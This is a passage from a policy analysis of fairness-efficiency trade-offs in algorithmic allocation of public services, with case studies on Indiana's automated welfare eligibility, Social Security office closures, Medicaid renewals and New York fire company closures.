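The loss of efficiency can be very small in practice. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020) measured it in four settings in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*. Johnson County, Kansas, wanted to offer mental health support to 500 people at risk of going back to jail. San Jose, California, inspects apartment buildings for safety but cannot visit all 4,500 every year. El Salvador's education ministry could support only some of the pupils likely to drop out, and the researchers looked for the 10,000 at highest risk in the state of San Salvador. For the fourth setting, they used public data from DonorsChoose, a crowdfunding site for teachers, and considered hypothetical help for 1,000 classroom projects that might go unfunded.

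In each setting the researchers trained models on past data and compared groups by the share of people (or buildings, or projects) in need that the programme would reach. In Kansas this share was 50% higher for white people than for non-white people. The largest disparity, between Salvadoran pupils who were old for their grade and other pupils, was as much as 250%. The researchers then set a separate cutoff for each group so that the programme would reach the same share of those in need in every group, without changing the total number of places. They set the cutoffs on one period's data and tested them on the next. The disparities shrank substantially, and the share of places going to those in need changed by no more than one percentage point, which is at most five of the 500 places in Kansas.

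An equity rule reduces efficiency only slightly because the people who gain or lose places are all near the cutoff. Suppose an agency serves everyone whose predicted risk is above 50%. To reach more of group B, it lowers that group's cutoff to 45% and raises group A's to 55%. The people who lose places have an average risk of about 52.5%, and the people who gain them about 47.5%. For every 20 places that move from group A to group B, the agency therefore serves about one fewer person in need.

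Rodolfa and colleagues repeated the Kansas test with shorter and longer lists, and the loss of efficiency was negligible at every length. They suggest that scarcity may help keep the loss small, though they did not test their explanation. When places are few, the cutoff is high, and many people in need are just above and just below it. A larger programme reaches further down the list, where people in need are more thinly spread, so closing the same disparity takes a bigger change in the cutoffs. They expect a larger loss where the data predict need much less well for one group than for another. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2022), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, found a related pattern in five datasets. If an agency tolerates small differences between groups, many models satisfy several measures of fairness at once, and there can be more such models when places are fewer.

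### Tree inspections in New York

New York City's parks department inspects street trees after residents report damage or danger. In 2019 it received 93,570 requests and carried out 51,610 inspections. It divides its inspectors among the five boroughs and often misses the response times it publicly promises for each type of problem. Liu and Garg (2024), in *Redesigning Service Level Agreements*, simulated other ways of dividing the inspectors and ordering their work, using the actual requests and daily number of inspections.

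Liu and Garg measured inefficiency as the total delay, weighted by how serious each problem was, with a heavy penalty for requests that nobody inspected. They measured inequity as the gap between the longest and shortest weighted borough delays for each type of problem, summed over all types. The table sets actual practice at 100, and lower numbers are better. They designed the policies with data from 2019, so the 2022 results are a test on new data.

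| Simulated policy | Cost of delay, 2019 | Inequity, 2019 | Cost of delay, 2022 | Inequity, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most efficient | 89.8 | 117.9 | 82.0 | 14.7 |
| Balanced | 91.5 | 59.7 | 85.5 | 10.4 |
| Most equitable | 106.2 | 28.1 | 102.4 | 7.5 |

The balanced policy did better than actual practice on both measures in both years, so the department could have improved efficiency and equity at once. One reason is that a long delay in one borough also raises the citywide total. Poor management also made the service less efficient and less equitable. Inspectors were supposed to handle reports of the same type oldest first, but about 29% of reports of dangerous trees waited longer than a later report from the same borough.

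Bertsimas and colleagues define the price of equity by comparing a fair policy with the most efficient one. By that definition, Liu and Garg's most equitable policy raised the cost of delay by 18% in 2019 and 25% in 2022. Liu and Garg call the price small because they compare the policy with actual practice in 2019, against which it raised the cost by only 6%. Their balanced policy raised the cost by only 2% over the most efficient policy in 2019 while halving the inequity. As with the swaps near the cutoff, the first steps towards equity sacrificed little efficiency, and the last ones sacrificed much more.

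These figures depend on choices that the researchers made with the department. They decided themselves how important each type of problem was, and they dropped their first measure of inequity because it led to policies that heavily penalized boroughs with few requests.

### Police officers in Philadelphia

In *Fair Algorithms for Learning in Allocation Problems* (2018), Elzayn, Jabbari and colleagues used Philadelphia's crime reports from 2006 to 2016 to simulate dividing different numbers of police officers among 21 districts. They assumed that each officer would catch one criminal as long as the district had any left to catch. Policing is not clearly a benefit to a district, but the arithmetic is the same as for a service that is. Their equity rule limited how far a criminal's chance of being caught could differ between districts. With 400 officers, a limit of four percentage points did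 not reduce the total number caught. With 50 officers, the limit had to be loosened to ten points to avoid a reduction. For any given limit, the loss generally shrank as the number of officers grew.

This pattern arises partly because officers come in whole numbers. District 1 has about 11 reported crimes a day, so one officer changes the chance there by about nine percentage points, and a small force may have to leave some officers unassigned to meet a tight limit. This constraint matters more for an agency that divides 20 caseworkers among its offices than for one that gives thousands of people a place each.

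### When the price has no limit

Bachmat and Livni Navon (2026), in *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings*, prove that some equity rules can eliminate nearly all efficiency when places are limited. Suppose the southern records in the earlier example are so sparse that only one place in 40 there reaches someone in need. To reach equal numbers in both districts, the agency has to put 96 places in the south and 4 in the north. It then reaches an average of 2.4 people in each district, or about 5 in all, when it could have reached 60 without the rule. This is a loss of 92%, and the loss approaches 100% as the southern records get worse.

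The result holds for max-min fairness and for equal opportunity, which gives people in need the same chance of a place regardless of group. When need is equally common in both groups, the two rules require the same allocation. Equal opportunity was meant to compensate groups about which an agency knows little. When the number of places is fixed, it does this by giving most of them to the group for which the agency is least able to use them well.

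Rodolfa and colleagues also equalized the share of people in need reached, with almost no loss of efficiency, so the difference in results must come from the data. In their four settings, the underserved group still had plenty of people just below the cutoff whose risk was nearly as high as that of the people who lost places. In the case that Bachmat and Livni Navon describe, the model cannot pick out anyone in the underserved group, so each place moved there is largely wasted. A large gap between groups is therefore no sign that closing it will greatly reduce efficiency. Closing the 250% gap in El Salvador reduced it by almost nothing. An agency can estimate the loss from its own records by checking how often the next people in line in each group turned out to need the service.

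Bachmat and Livni Navon also show that the benefit lost under other rules is bounded. With two groups of equal size, their version of proportional fairness keeps at least about half of the greatest possible benefit. They also propose achievable equal opportunity, which compares the number of people reached in each group with the number the agency could have reached by giving that group every place. In the example, these maximums are 60 in the north and 2.5 in the south. An equal split achieves half of each and reaches about 31 people.

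The efficiency loss from an equity rule can be large even when it is bounded. An equal split uses 50 places in the south to reach about one person. Since the first improvements in prediction usually help the most, the agency might do better to spend some of the money on finding out who in the south needs help.

### What a smaller budget does to the price

Liu and Garg derive a formula for a simplified city with two boroughs and one type of problem. The extra cost of delay under the most equitable policy is

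α × (√(λ₁r₁) − √(λ₂r₂))² / (C − λ₁ − λ₂)

*C* is the number of problems the city can handle in a day, λ is the number reported each day in a borough, *r* is their average risk, and α depends on how strict the city's promise is. The denominator is the city's spare capacity. If the city can handle 110 problems a day and receives 100, a cut to 105 halves its spare capacity from 10 to 5 and doubles the extra cost.

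But the total cost of delay under the most efficient policy also doubles, so the extra cost stays the same as a percentage of that total. If one borough's risk-weighted workload is four times the other's, the most equitable policy adds 11% at any budget. The formula applies only if the city can handle every report, and New York inspects only about 60% of them.

When a cutoff determines who gets help, reducing the number of places can also change the percentage of efficiency lost. In the programme with 1,000 applicants, reserving fixed shares of places for the other categories did not reduce the number of high-need people helped when there were 500 places, but halved it when there were 200 or 100.

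The conjecture by Rodolfa and colleagues implies instead that an equity rule may reduce efficiency less as the list gets shorter. That is plausible when every group has people with clearly high scores. If only one group does, a shorter list is more likely to consist entirely of that group, and an equity rule then forces the agency to choose people it knows little about. A budget cut is therefore not in itself a reason to drop an equity rule, but the agency should recalculate the efficiency loss at the new budget and check that the rule still has an effect. For example, a rule that two groups' receipt rates may differ by at most ten percentage points has no effect once neither rate can exceed 10%.

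### Those in greatest need or those who would gain most?

Equity between groups is easier to weigh against efficiency than priority for the worst-off is. People can agree on what counts as a benefit and argue only about how much of it to give up for the sake of equity between groups. When the worst-off get priority, the person in greatest need may not be the one who would gain most, and people then disagree about what counts as a benefit.

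Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2025), in *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation*, examined the conflict between efficiency and equity in a charity's cash transfer programme in Kenya. Anti-poverty programmes usually target the most deprived households. The researchers trained models to predict how deprived each household was and how much a transfer would help it. They concluded that choosing households by deprivation alone is unattractive unless the planner's preferences are "extremely redistributive".

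An invented example shows what that condition means. A household living on $1 a day would gain 10 cents a day from a grant, and a household living on $2 would gain 25 cents. If every cent counts equally, the second household should get the grant. It should still get the grant if a cent counts twice as much for the household with half the income, because its 25 cents are then worth the same as 12.5 cents to the poorer household. If a cent counts four times as much for the poorer household, the 25 cents are worth the same as only 6.25, and the poorer household should get the grant.

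The study therefore shows which weights would justify giving priority to those in greatest need, but it cannot show that those weights are wrong. Someone can accept the data and still think that the worst-off should come first, even if others would gain more. The finding also applies only to rules based on deprivation alone, so it does not rule out a rule that combines need and gain.

Haushofer and colleagues also warn in the 2022 working paper that a planner using simpler prediction models could reach a different conclusion. An agency with ordinary software and no experimental data might wrongly decide that its neediest applicants have little to gain.

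Efficiency and equity no longer conflict when there are enough places for both kinds of applicant, but the conflict returns when places are cut. Austria's employment service, for example, chose to concentrate its funding on jobseekers with middling prospects, who it thought would gain the most from support.

### How much would the public give up?

In *Popular Support for Balancing Equity and Efficiency in Resource Allocation*, Koenecke, Giannella and colleagues asked the public about a real trade-off of this kind. GetCalFresh, an online service that helps Californians apply for food stamps, finds many applicants through Google ads. In San Diego County, about 23% of adults in poverty mainly speak Spanish at home, but only about 7% of the applicants who came through the ads applied in Spanish. Reaching Spanish speakers cost more. The money that brought in one Spanish-speaking applicant would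 have brought in six English speakers under one of Google's automatic bidding methods and three under another.

At the six-to-one rate, spending the whole daily budget on English ads would bring in about 39 applicants, 3 of them Spanish speakers. Spending it all on Spanish ads would bring in 20, 13 of them Spanish speakers. A mix in which Spanish speakers made up 23% of applicants would bring in about 31. Proportional reach means about eight fewer applicants a day than English ads alone, a price of fairness of about 20%.

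The researchers recruited 2,000 Americans, all Republicans or Democrats, and kept the 1,532 who passed checks on attention and understanding. They randomly assigned each person to one of the two real cost ratios or to one of three invented ones, in which English speakers cost at least as much as Spanish speakers. Each person learned that 23% of people in poverty in San Diego spoke Spanish, and then compared six ways to spend the budget in all 15 possible pairs. The researchers weighted the answers to match the US population.

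At the six-to-one rate, 27% of Democrats and 48% of Republicans most often chose the option with the most applicants. At the three-to-one rate, the shares were 26% and 46%. Most people in both parties were willing to lose some applicants to reach more Spanish speakers, but fewer would accept the full loss that proportional reach required. In a direct choice between the most efficient option and the proportional one at six to one, about 63% of Democrats and 42% of Republicans chose the proportional one.

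The answers changed when the researchers asked about individuals. Most people in both parties chose to help three or six English speakers rather than one Spanish speaker. Koenecke and colleagues argue that people care about the make-up of the whole group of applicants, which this question misses. That would explain why many people chose options in the middle, since anyone who gave each applicant a fixed value would always choose an extreme. But telling people about the 23% may have suggested a target, and doubling the cost hardly changed their choices, which raises doubts about how closely they weighed it. The survey was in English, and the researchers lacked the money to target people who receive food stamps. GetCalFresh has since changed its advertising budget to bring the share of Spanish speakers close to 23%.

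### Writing the choice down

An agency can put a choice like GetCalFresh's into its allocation rule as a minimum coverage rule, a requirement to serve at least a certain share of people. Cerulli (2026), in *Optimal Policy Learning under Budget and Coverage Constraints*, considers an employment agency that wants the largest total gain from training, has a fixed budget, and must train at least a set share of the unemployed. The best rule trains a person if

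gain + ν ≥ λ × cost

where λ is the benefit the agency could get from one more unit of money, and ν is the benefit it gives up for each extra person that the coverage rule requires. If the agency would have met the requirement anyway, ν is zero and the rule has no effect on who gets a place.

Suppose the agency has $100,000. Some people would gain 8 points from training that costs $4,000, and others would gain 1 point from training that costs $1,000. The most efficient choice is to train 25 people of the first kind, for a total of 200 points. If the agency has to train at least 40 people, its best choice is 20 of each kind, for 180 points. The rule therefore lowers the total gain by 10%, and each further person it required would lower it by about 1.3 points.

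| Budget | Best total gain | Best total gain with at least 40 people | Price of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 200 | 180 | 10% |
| $64,000 | 128 | 96 | 25% |
| $40,000 | 80 | 40 | 50% |

With a budget below $40,000, the agency cannot meet the requirement. A minimum set as a number of people therefore reduces efficiency more with each budget cut and eventually becomes impossible to meet, whereas a minimum set as a share of the places shrinks with the budget.

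The example also shows a danger in setting a minimum only for the total number of people trained. To train 40 people, the agency drops five who are expensive to train and adds 20 who are cheap. In Cerulli's example, the expensive ones are people with few skills or fragile backgrounds, so a rule that sounds inclusive could exclude some of the people it was meant to protect. A separate minimum for that group avoids this, because ν is then added only to its members' gains. Whoever sets such a minimum has to name the group and the share, and the agency can then publish how much efficiency the rule gives up at the current budget.

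## Who bears the cost when administration is made cheaper?

Equity rules like these divide places among people who have applied. Some eligible people never apply, and others apply but fail on the paperwork, so a programme can shrink even if nobody changes its rules or its ranking. Take-up is the share of eligible people who receive a benefit. *Thousands of Hoosiers not enrolling in federal safety net programs* (Gerber, 2026), an article on Indiana, reports a study finding that more than 30% of people eligible for SNAP, the federal food aid formerly called food stamps, do not receive it.

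Take-up depends partly on how an agency checks who qualifies. An agency can spend less on checking by doing the work more cheaply, for example by looking up someone's income in tax records instead of asking for pay stubs. It can also spend less by leaving more of the work to the applicant.

### Where the work goes

When an agency dismisses caseworkers, closes an office or drops interviews, applicants take on much of the work of finding the right form, collecting documents, noticing missing pages and explaining unusual cases. They fill in the form without help, wait on the phone and repeat the process at each renewal. Researchers call these demands administrative burdens. People who cannot meet them drop out, even if they still qualify.

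Suppose an office pays 10,000 people $2,000 a year each. It dismisses ten caseworkers who cost $50,000 each, which saves $500,000. Without their help, 500 eligible people fail to renew, and spending on benefits falls by $1 million. The other 9,500 people each spend three more hours a year on forms and calls, which costs them $285,000 if their time is worth $10 an hour. The agency records a saving of $1.5 million, but $1 million of that is benefits that eligible people lost, and no one records the extra hours.

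Some economists have defended such burdens as a way of targeting benefits. Nichols and Zeckhauser argued in 1982 that a tedious application might discourage people who could earn good money in the same hours, leaving more for those in need. But Deshpande and Li (2019) show in *Who Is Screened Out?* that the same model gives the opposite result if applying is harder for people with less ability. An afternoon in a queue costs a well-paid worker the most in lost earnings, whereas a complicated form is hardest for someone who reads poorly or is ill. Who drops out therefore has to be measured.

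### Indiana's call centres

In December 2006, Indiana signed a ten-year, $1.3 billion contract for IBM to process applications and renewals for SNAP, Medicaid and TANF (cash aid for poor families with children). Governor Mitch Daniels had called the existing system wasteful and prone to error and fraud. State officials also expected online and telephone applications to be more convenient. About 1,500 of the welfare agency's 2,200 employees moved to IBM's call centres, but the state still made the final decision on each case.

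Wu and Meyer (2023), in *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs*, measured the system's effects using its gradual rollout. The state started with rural counties and left the most populous ones until later.

| Start of automation | Counties added | Area |
|---|---|---|
| October 2007 | 12 | Rural north-central Indiana |
| March 2008 | 27 | South and centre, including Bloomington and Terre Haute |
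| May 2008 | 20 | Southwest and northeast, including Fort Wayne and Evansville |

The state halted the expansion in January 2009 because the system was performing badly. By then it covered 59 of 92 counties and 48% of the state's welfare cases, but not Indianapolis. In December 2009 the state ended the contract and returned eligibility work to local offices, with more face-to-face contact.

Under the old system, each caseworker had a list of families and guided them through the process. IBM's system put separate tasks in a computerized queue, so callers spoke to a different person each time. Call centres left tens of thousands of calls unanswered. Staff often treated a mistake on a form as a refusal to cooperate, and their notices did not say what the mistake was. Clients also had to resubmit documents that the state held only on paper. The backlog of documents grew from about 11,000 in December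 2007 to nearly 283,000 by early 2009. One woman missed her renewal interview because she was in hospital with terminal cancer. She phoned the call centre to explain, but lost her benefits anyway.

Wu and Meyer had records on nearly 3 million recipients. They compared enrolment in the automated counties with enrolment in the others, before and after automation, and left out the two largest counties because these were too different from the rest. SNAP enrolment in the two groups had moved in parallel for 18 years before automation, then diverged. Enrolment in Social Security and Medicare, which IBM did not handle, hardly diverged.

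| Programme | Usual time between renewals | Enrolment after one year, relative to other counties | Enrolment after six years | Rise in the share leaving each month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TANF | 6 months | −24% | No difference | 1.05 points |
| SNAP | 6 to 12 months | −15% | −3% | 0.74 points |
| Medicaid | 12 months | −4% | −2% | 0.04 points |

New enrolment fell by similar amounts in all three programmes, but more people left the programmes that asked for proof of eligibility more often. TANF recipients also had to report every change in income, which gave them more chances to make a mistake. To check whether TANF had more vulnerable recipients, Wu and Meyer looked at people who were on all three programmes before automation. Over the next three years, TANF enrolment in this group fell by 11.5%, SNAP enrolment by 4.2% and Medicaid enrolment hardly at all. Since these were the same people,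 most of the difference came from the programmes' procedures.

The gap in TANF later closed, probably because time limits would have removed most 2007 recipients within a few years anyway. The gap in SNAP shrank to 3%, a difference that could be due to chance. Medicaid enrolment was still 2% lower four years after the contract ended, but this estimate is the least certain of the three because it loses statistical significance when Wu and Meyer allow for neighbouring counties changing together.

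### Lost at entry, lost at renewal

People who joined SNAP in the automated counties had earlier incomes 8.9% lower than new recipients elsewhere, and their disability rate was 6.7% higher. The system therefore deterred better-off applicants more than poorer ones, as Nichols and Zeckhauser would have predicted.

The pattern reversed at renewal. People who left SNAP in the automated counties had earlier incomes 7.9% lower than people who left elsewhere, and a disability rate 5.1% higher. They had also been on the programme longer and were slightly more likely to be non-white. Wu and Meyer suggest that burdens drive out both the least and the most needy. The least needy tend to give up when they first apply because they can manage without the benefit. People who reach renewal depend on it more, and those who fail there are often the least able to cope with the process.

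The two effects partly offset each other in the averages. People still on SNAP in the automated counties had incomes 2.8% lower than recipients elsewhere, so an official who looked only at current recipients would have concluded that automation improved targeting. That comparison, like any measure of targeting efficiency, leaves out the eligible people who lost their benefits.

Automation may also have removed some people who did not qualify. The share of SNAP cases with overpayments fell sharply in Indiana after 2008 compared with the rest of the country, and reducing fraud was one of the state's aims. Henrik Kleven and Wojciech Kopczuk argue that a burdensome process can be worthwhile if it keeps out many ineligible people and turns away only a few additional eligible ones. Wu and Meyer reply that in Indiana the wrongful losses fell mainly on the needier. The overpayment data cover the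 whole state, so they cannot show how much of the improvement came from the automated counties.

Enrolment also fell more in poorer automated counties, which had more people who depended on the benefits and lost the most help in getting them. Over three years, the fall in automated counties with above-median poverty was larger by 8.3 percentage points for SNAP and 14 points for TANF.

### What it costs to close an office

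Deshpande and Li estimated the monetary value of such losses. The US Social Security Administration has about 1,230 field offices, where staff help people apply for disability benefits, among other things. Examiners elsewhere make the medical decisions, so closing an office makes it harder to apply but does not change who qualifies. The agency closed 118 offices between 2000 and 2014. Deshpande and Li compared areas that had just lost their nearest office with areas that lost theirs several years later.

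Applications fell by 10% and the number of people awarded benefits fell by 16%, so the people who gave up were more likely to have qualified than those who still applied. According to a summary by the Becker Friedman Institute, applications fell by 34% among people with moderately severe conditions but by only 3% among those with the most severe. They fell by 14% among people who had not finished high school and by 5% among college graduates.

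Deshpande and Li attribute 54% of the fall in applications to crowding at the remaining offices, where waits grew by 36% and processing times by 12%, and only 4% to longer drives. They attribute the rest to other difficulties of switching offices, such as finding out where to go. People could apply by phone, or online for one of the two disability programmes, but these options did not replace the help the offices had given.

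The table shows their estimates of the annual costs and benefits of closing one office, assuming that everyone who qualifies under current rules deserves the benefit.

| Item | $ million a year |
|---|---|
| Value of benefits lost near the closed office | 2.2 |
| Value of benefits lost near neighbouring offices | 8.7 |
| Applicants' extra time, and earnings lost through delay | 1.9 |
| **Total costs** | **12.8** |
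| Agency's saving from processing fewer applications | 1.4 |
| Agency's saving on rent | 0.5 |
| Time saved by people who did not apply | 0.5 |
| **Total benefits** | **2.4** |

The costs of the closings are 5.4 times the benefits, and the net cost of all 118 is about $1.2 billion. The agency saves $1.9 million on each office, but $1.4 million of that comes from fewer people applying. Most of the lost benefits would have gone to people near neighbouring offices, which stayed open but had to serve more people.

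These figures depend on two judgements. Deshpande and Li treat a dollar as worth more to a disabled person, whose income is typically lower, than to the average taxpayer. If they give this difference much more weight, the cost of a closing rises to $111 million. They also have to decide who deserves disability benefits. If only people with severe or very severe conditions do, the costs of a closing are 1.5 times its benefits. If only people with very severe conditions do, the costs are 0.4 times the benefits and closing offices is worthwhile, because most of the lost payments then count as savings. Someone who thinks the current rules are much too generous could therefore defend the closings, but that is an argument for changing the rules, since the closings cut payments to people who were still legally entitled to them.

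The cost also depended on which offices closed. Using figures from 1999, Deshpande and Li estimate an average net cost of $6.9 million for the offices the agency closed. The 118 least costly closings, mostly in rural areas with fewer people to serve, would have averaged $2.7 million.

In Indiana, burdens at entry mostly discouraged better-off people, whereas the office closings discouraged people who would have qualified. The difference may come from the applications, since a disability claim requires detailed medical and work histories, and losing help with it may hurt people with little schooling most. Deshpande and Li cite an experiment in Indonesia, where requiring households to apply in person instead of enrolling them automatically discouraged richer households more than poorer ones. Burdens that mostly take time seem to target aid better than burdens that require skill with paperwork.

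### Indiana's falling rolls in 2025 and 2026

The One Big Beautiful Bill Act of 2025 cut SNAP funding by $186 billion, the largest cut in the programme's history, according to Indiana Public Media's *Indiana families dropped from SNAP as state and federal changes collide*. It extended work requirements to many adults aged 55 to 64. It also cut Medicaid spending by 12% and required states to contribute more, according to Indiana Public Media's *The human cost of fighting fraud, ending emergency Medicaid*. When IBM ran Indiana's call centres, the federal government paid for SNAP benefits, so most of the saving when someone lost them went to Washington. States keep more of that saving as their required contribution rises.

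The number of people on SNAP in Indiana fell nearly 14%, from 588,184 in April 2025 to 508,166 in April 2026. News From The States' *Thousands of Hoosiers removed from food assistance* (2026) reports that nearly 13,000 people lost SNAP between October and November 2025, just after the federal changes took effect. That was more than ten times the number in the previous month. The timing suggests the new rules caused much of the fall. The SNAP totals do not show how many of those people had become ineligible and how many had failed to prove they still qualified.

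Indiana's Medicaid records do separate the two. Smith (2026) reports in *More than numbers* that enrolment fell by more than 343,000 people, or 18.5%, in the year to June 2026. The table combines Smith's figures for June 2026 with News From The States' figures for all renewals due since March 2025.

| Outcome of renewal | March 2025 to June 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Renewed | 44.5% | 18.9% |
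| Closed for missing paperwork | 31.9% | 35.1% |
| Found ineligible | 7.7% | 7.1% |
| Other, including cases still pending | 15.9% | 38.9% |

Over the whole period, about four in five of the closures with a recorded reason were procedural, meaning that the state had not received a requested form or document by the deadline. Some people had probably moved, found other insurance or begun to earn too much. But in September 2025 the state moved to close more than 57,000 cases, and about 55% of the people affected were back on Medicaid within a year. Nearly 20,000 had sent in information before their closure took effect. Some of those who returned may have become eligible again after a change in income, so the return rate is not an exact measure of wrongful closures, but that many returns are hard to explain unless many people had qualified all along.

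The state's Family and Social Services Administration (FSSA) attributes part of the decline to more accurate checks. In 2025, it began sending letters that recipients must return, according to The Indiana Citizen. Its head, Mitch Roob, credited those letters, among other measures, when he announced that Medicaid had returned $310 million to the state budget. He also said of recipients, "It is not even FSSA's job to keep you eligible."

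The checks have not made administration cheaper. In April 2026 the agency announced that it was hiring 400 people to help with them, so the saving comes from lower spending on benefits. People outside the agency also now do part of the work. Eskenazi Health, a hospital system in Indianapolis, employs more than 90 specialists to help patients get or regain coverage. Its chief executive told Smith that emergency visits had risen by 73% since April and that the share of admitted patients without insurance had tripled. The rise in emergency visits may have other causes, but hospitals generally have to examine and stabilize patients whether or not they can pay, so some of the cost of lost coverage passes to them.

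Children have lost coverage too. About 174,000 fewer were on Medicaid or the related children's programme in April 2026 than in January 2025, a fall of about 20%. A child can often stay eligible when a parent does not, but families tend to renew together, so one missed letter can end coverage for all of them. The agency does not record outcomes by county or how people send in their documents, so nobody can use its data to find out whether some counties lose more eligible people than others or which part of the process fails most often.

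### Automation that raises take-up

Indiana has also used automation to keep people enrolled. In an automatic ("ex parte") renewal, the agency checks government records of income and other facts, and if they show that someone still qualifies, it renews their coverage without asking them for anything. Indiana completed between about 49,000 and 57,000 automatic renewals a month from March to August 2025. The number fell to about 20,000 a month from September and to 11,201 in March 2026.

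Paperwork closures were also unusually common from September to December, at 36% to 40% of renewals each month. The agency's only explanation to Smith for the decline in automatic renewals was that state and federal rules now required stricter checks. People who lose an automatic renewal have to send in documents instead, and some will fail to do so. The decline may therefore have caused more closures, though the timing does not prove it.

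Deshpande and Li collected earlier estimates of how much such choices matter in several programmes. The table shows these beside their own estimates and Wu and Meyer's.

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Automatic enrolment in a workplace pension | 130% more people enrolled |
| Electronic filing of tax returns | 12% more claims for a tax credit for low earners |
| New offices for a food programme for mothers and young children | 6% higher take-up nearby |
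| Online claims for unemployment benefit | No effect |
| Closing a Social Security field office | 16% fewer people awarded disability benefits |
| IBM's system in Indiana | 15% fewer people on SNAP after a year |

The estimates come from different benefits and populations, so their exact sizes are not comparable. At one extreme, automatic enrolment gives the pension to people who do nothing, while at the other, IBM's system took the benefit away from people who did nothing or whose documents went missing. Electronic filing and online claims fall in between, because they change how people send in a form but still require one.

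Automating the agency's part of the work can also help applicants, even if they still have to fill in the form. Wisconsin's licensing department used AI to save time on processing, which shortened the wait for nurses, contractors and others who need a licence before they can start work. Sidhu and Merluzzi (2026), in *Governments Are Counting AI Tools. They Should Be Measuring Public Value*, report that the department issued 35% more licences in 2023 and 2024 than in any earlier two-year period, and that earlier starts brought workers an estimated $54 million in extra wages. The count alone does not show whether the increase came from the AI or from a rise in applications.

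Dedyaev (2026), in *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration*, proposes a more general test, which is who bears the cost of a system's mistakes. In Los Angeles County, the government bears the cost of errors by a system that looks for people at risk of homelessness, because it may help someone who would have managed alone. Michigan's system for detecting unemployment fraud falsely accused tens of thousands of claimants, who bore the cost themselves. Dedyaev argues that budgets push agencies towards systems like Michigan's, because officials can count money recovered within a year but cannot easily count the crises they prevented. The argument rests on six American cases, which Dedyaev chose to trace how such systems change, not to represent all of them.

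Much current spending on government AI goes towards finding fraud and errors. Indiana, for example, plans to work with the federal government and the software company Oracle to identify Medicaid fraud using AI. Sidhu and Merluzzi note that agencies give less attention to using AI to help eligible people get benefits, although eligible Americans miss out on more than $140 billion in federal benefits each year, partly because the paperwork is too hard. Record matching could serve either purpose, since it can reveal undeclared income in one case and confirm a low income in another.

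Automatic renewal also costs taxpayers money, because records can be out of date and some people will keep a benefit after they stop qualifying. An agency that wanted to weigh this against wrongful closures would have to audit both. The SNAP audits that Wu and Meyer used sample people on the programme, so they can detect overpayments but not wrongful closures. If an agency judged new checks by such audits alone, it would count the overpayments they prevented but not the eligible people they removed.

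Indiana will soon have to make this choice again for the Healthy Indiana Plan, which covers about 487,000 low-income adults under Medicaid. From January 2027, members must show that they work, study or volunteer for at least 80 hours a month or earn at least $580, unless they qualify for an exception. Molloy (2026) reported in *Indiana* that state officials expect more than 58,000 people, about 12% of members, could lose coverage. The state could check many people's earnings against wage records without asking them for anything. It is unlikely to hold records of volunteering or informal work, so people who rely on those hours will have to send in proof.

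## What happened where an algorithm and a cut came together?

Indiana changed how it checked eligibility but not who was eligible, so researchers could trace the fall in enrolment to the new process. Causes are harder to trace when an agency adopts an algorithm while its service is shrinking, or appears to be. New York used mathematical models to help choose which fire companies to close. Arkansas replaced nurses' judgement with a formula that set disabled people's hours of home care. Austria planned to use a score to decide which jobseekers would get its most expensive support. Judging how far the algorithm was responsible requires knowing what was cut, who decided to cut it, what the algorithm decided, and who lost out.

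### New York closes fire companies

A fire company is a crew with its engine or ladder truck. In 1968, as the number of alarms rose fast, New York's fire department began a joint project with the New York City-Rand Institute, a local offshoot of the research organization RAND. According to the modellers' own account, *Improving the Deployment of New York City Fire Companies* (1975), the city disbanded six of its 375 companies in November 1972 and permanently moved seven others. That month it also began sending fewer companies at first to probably less serious alarms in districts with many fires.

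The city kept closing fire companies as it ran short of money. It closed 35 between 1972 and 1975, according to the trade magazine Fire Engineering (2012). In 1975 it also reduced engine crews from five firefighters to four, and ladder crews from six to five.

City officials made these decisions, informed by the institute's models. The models estimated how much longer engines would take to arrive if the city closed a company, and how to spread out the remaining companies. In its summary of *A Model for Predicting Average Fire Company Travel Times*, RAND says recent changes in the number and location of companies were based partially on its analysis.

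### The square-root law

Kolesar and Blum (1973), in *Square Root Laws for Fire Engine Response Distances*, supplied the basic formula:

average distance = *c* × √(area / available companies)

The constant *c* depends on the streets and on how the companies are spread out. If a region has four times as many companies, each covers a quarter of the area. That area is half as wide, so the average trip is half as long. Kolesar and Blum checked the formula against theoretical models, simulations and real measurements.

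Each extra company shortens the average trip by less than the one before. In a region of 16 square miles, with *c* at 0.5 (its value when companies are scattered at random and drive in straight lines), closing one of four available companies raises the average distance from 1 mile to 1.15 miles. Closing one of 16 raises it only from 0.5 to 0.52 miles. The formula therefore makes closings look least harmful where companies are densest, and cities tend to station the most companies where there are the most fires.

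Only available companies count, because a company at one fire cannot answer the next alarm. Suppose a district has 32 companies and three alarms an hour, and each alarm takes up four company-hours in total. On average, 12 companies are out and 20 are available. If the city closes eight, 12 are still out on average, so only 12 are available. The average distance rises by 29%, not the 15% a planner would get by counting all the companies. Ignall and Urbach (1975) described a related effect. When dispatchers send whichever companies are free from a fixed list, an alarm in a busy district gets fewer companies on average than an alarm in a quiet one.

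### A setting between efficiency and equality

The square-root law does not determine which district should have the shorter distances, and Kenneth Rider's allocation model left that choice to officials. In *A Parametric Model for the Allocation of Fire Companies* (1976), Rider explains that a single parameter shifts the allocation from minimizing travel time across the whole city to equalizing average travel times across regions. By 1976, Rider worked for the office that monitored the city's finances.

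A simplified version shows what the parameter does. Two districts each cover 16 square miles, and the busy one has eight times as many fires as the quiet one. If *c* is 0.5 and all companies are available, the average distance per fire is smallest when each district's number of companies is proportional to the two-thirds power of its number of fires, which gives the busy district four times as many companies. Making distances equal would require the same number of companies in each district.

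| Total companies | Setting | Busy district | Quiet district | Distance, busy (miles) | Distance, quiet (miles) | Average per fire (miles) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Least average distance | 32 | 8 | 0.35 | 0.71 | 0.39 |
| 30 | Least average distance | 24 | 6 | 0.41 | 0.82 | 0.45 |
| 30 | In between | 20 | 10 | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.47 |
| 30 | Equal distances | 15 | 15 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.52 |

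If the city closes ten companies and keeps the first setting, eight of them come from the busy district because most of the companies were there. Each district loses a quarter of its companies. The ratio between the two distances stays the same while the absolute gap grows, as in the waiting-time problem that Singh and colleagues studied.

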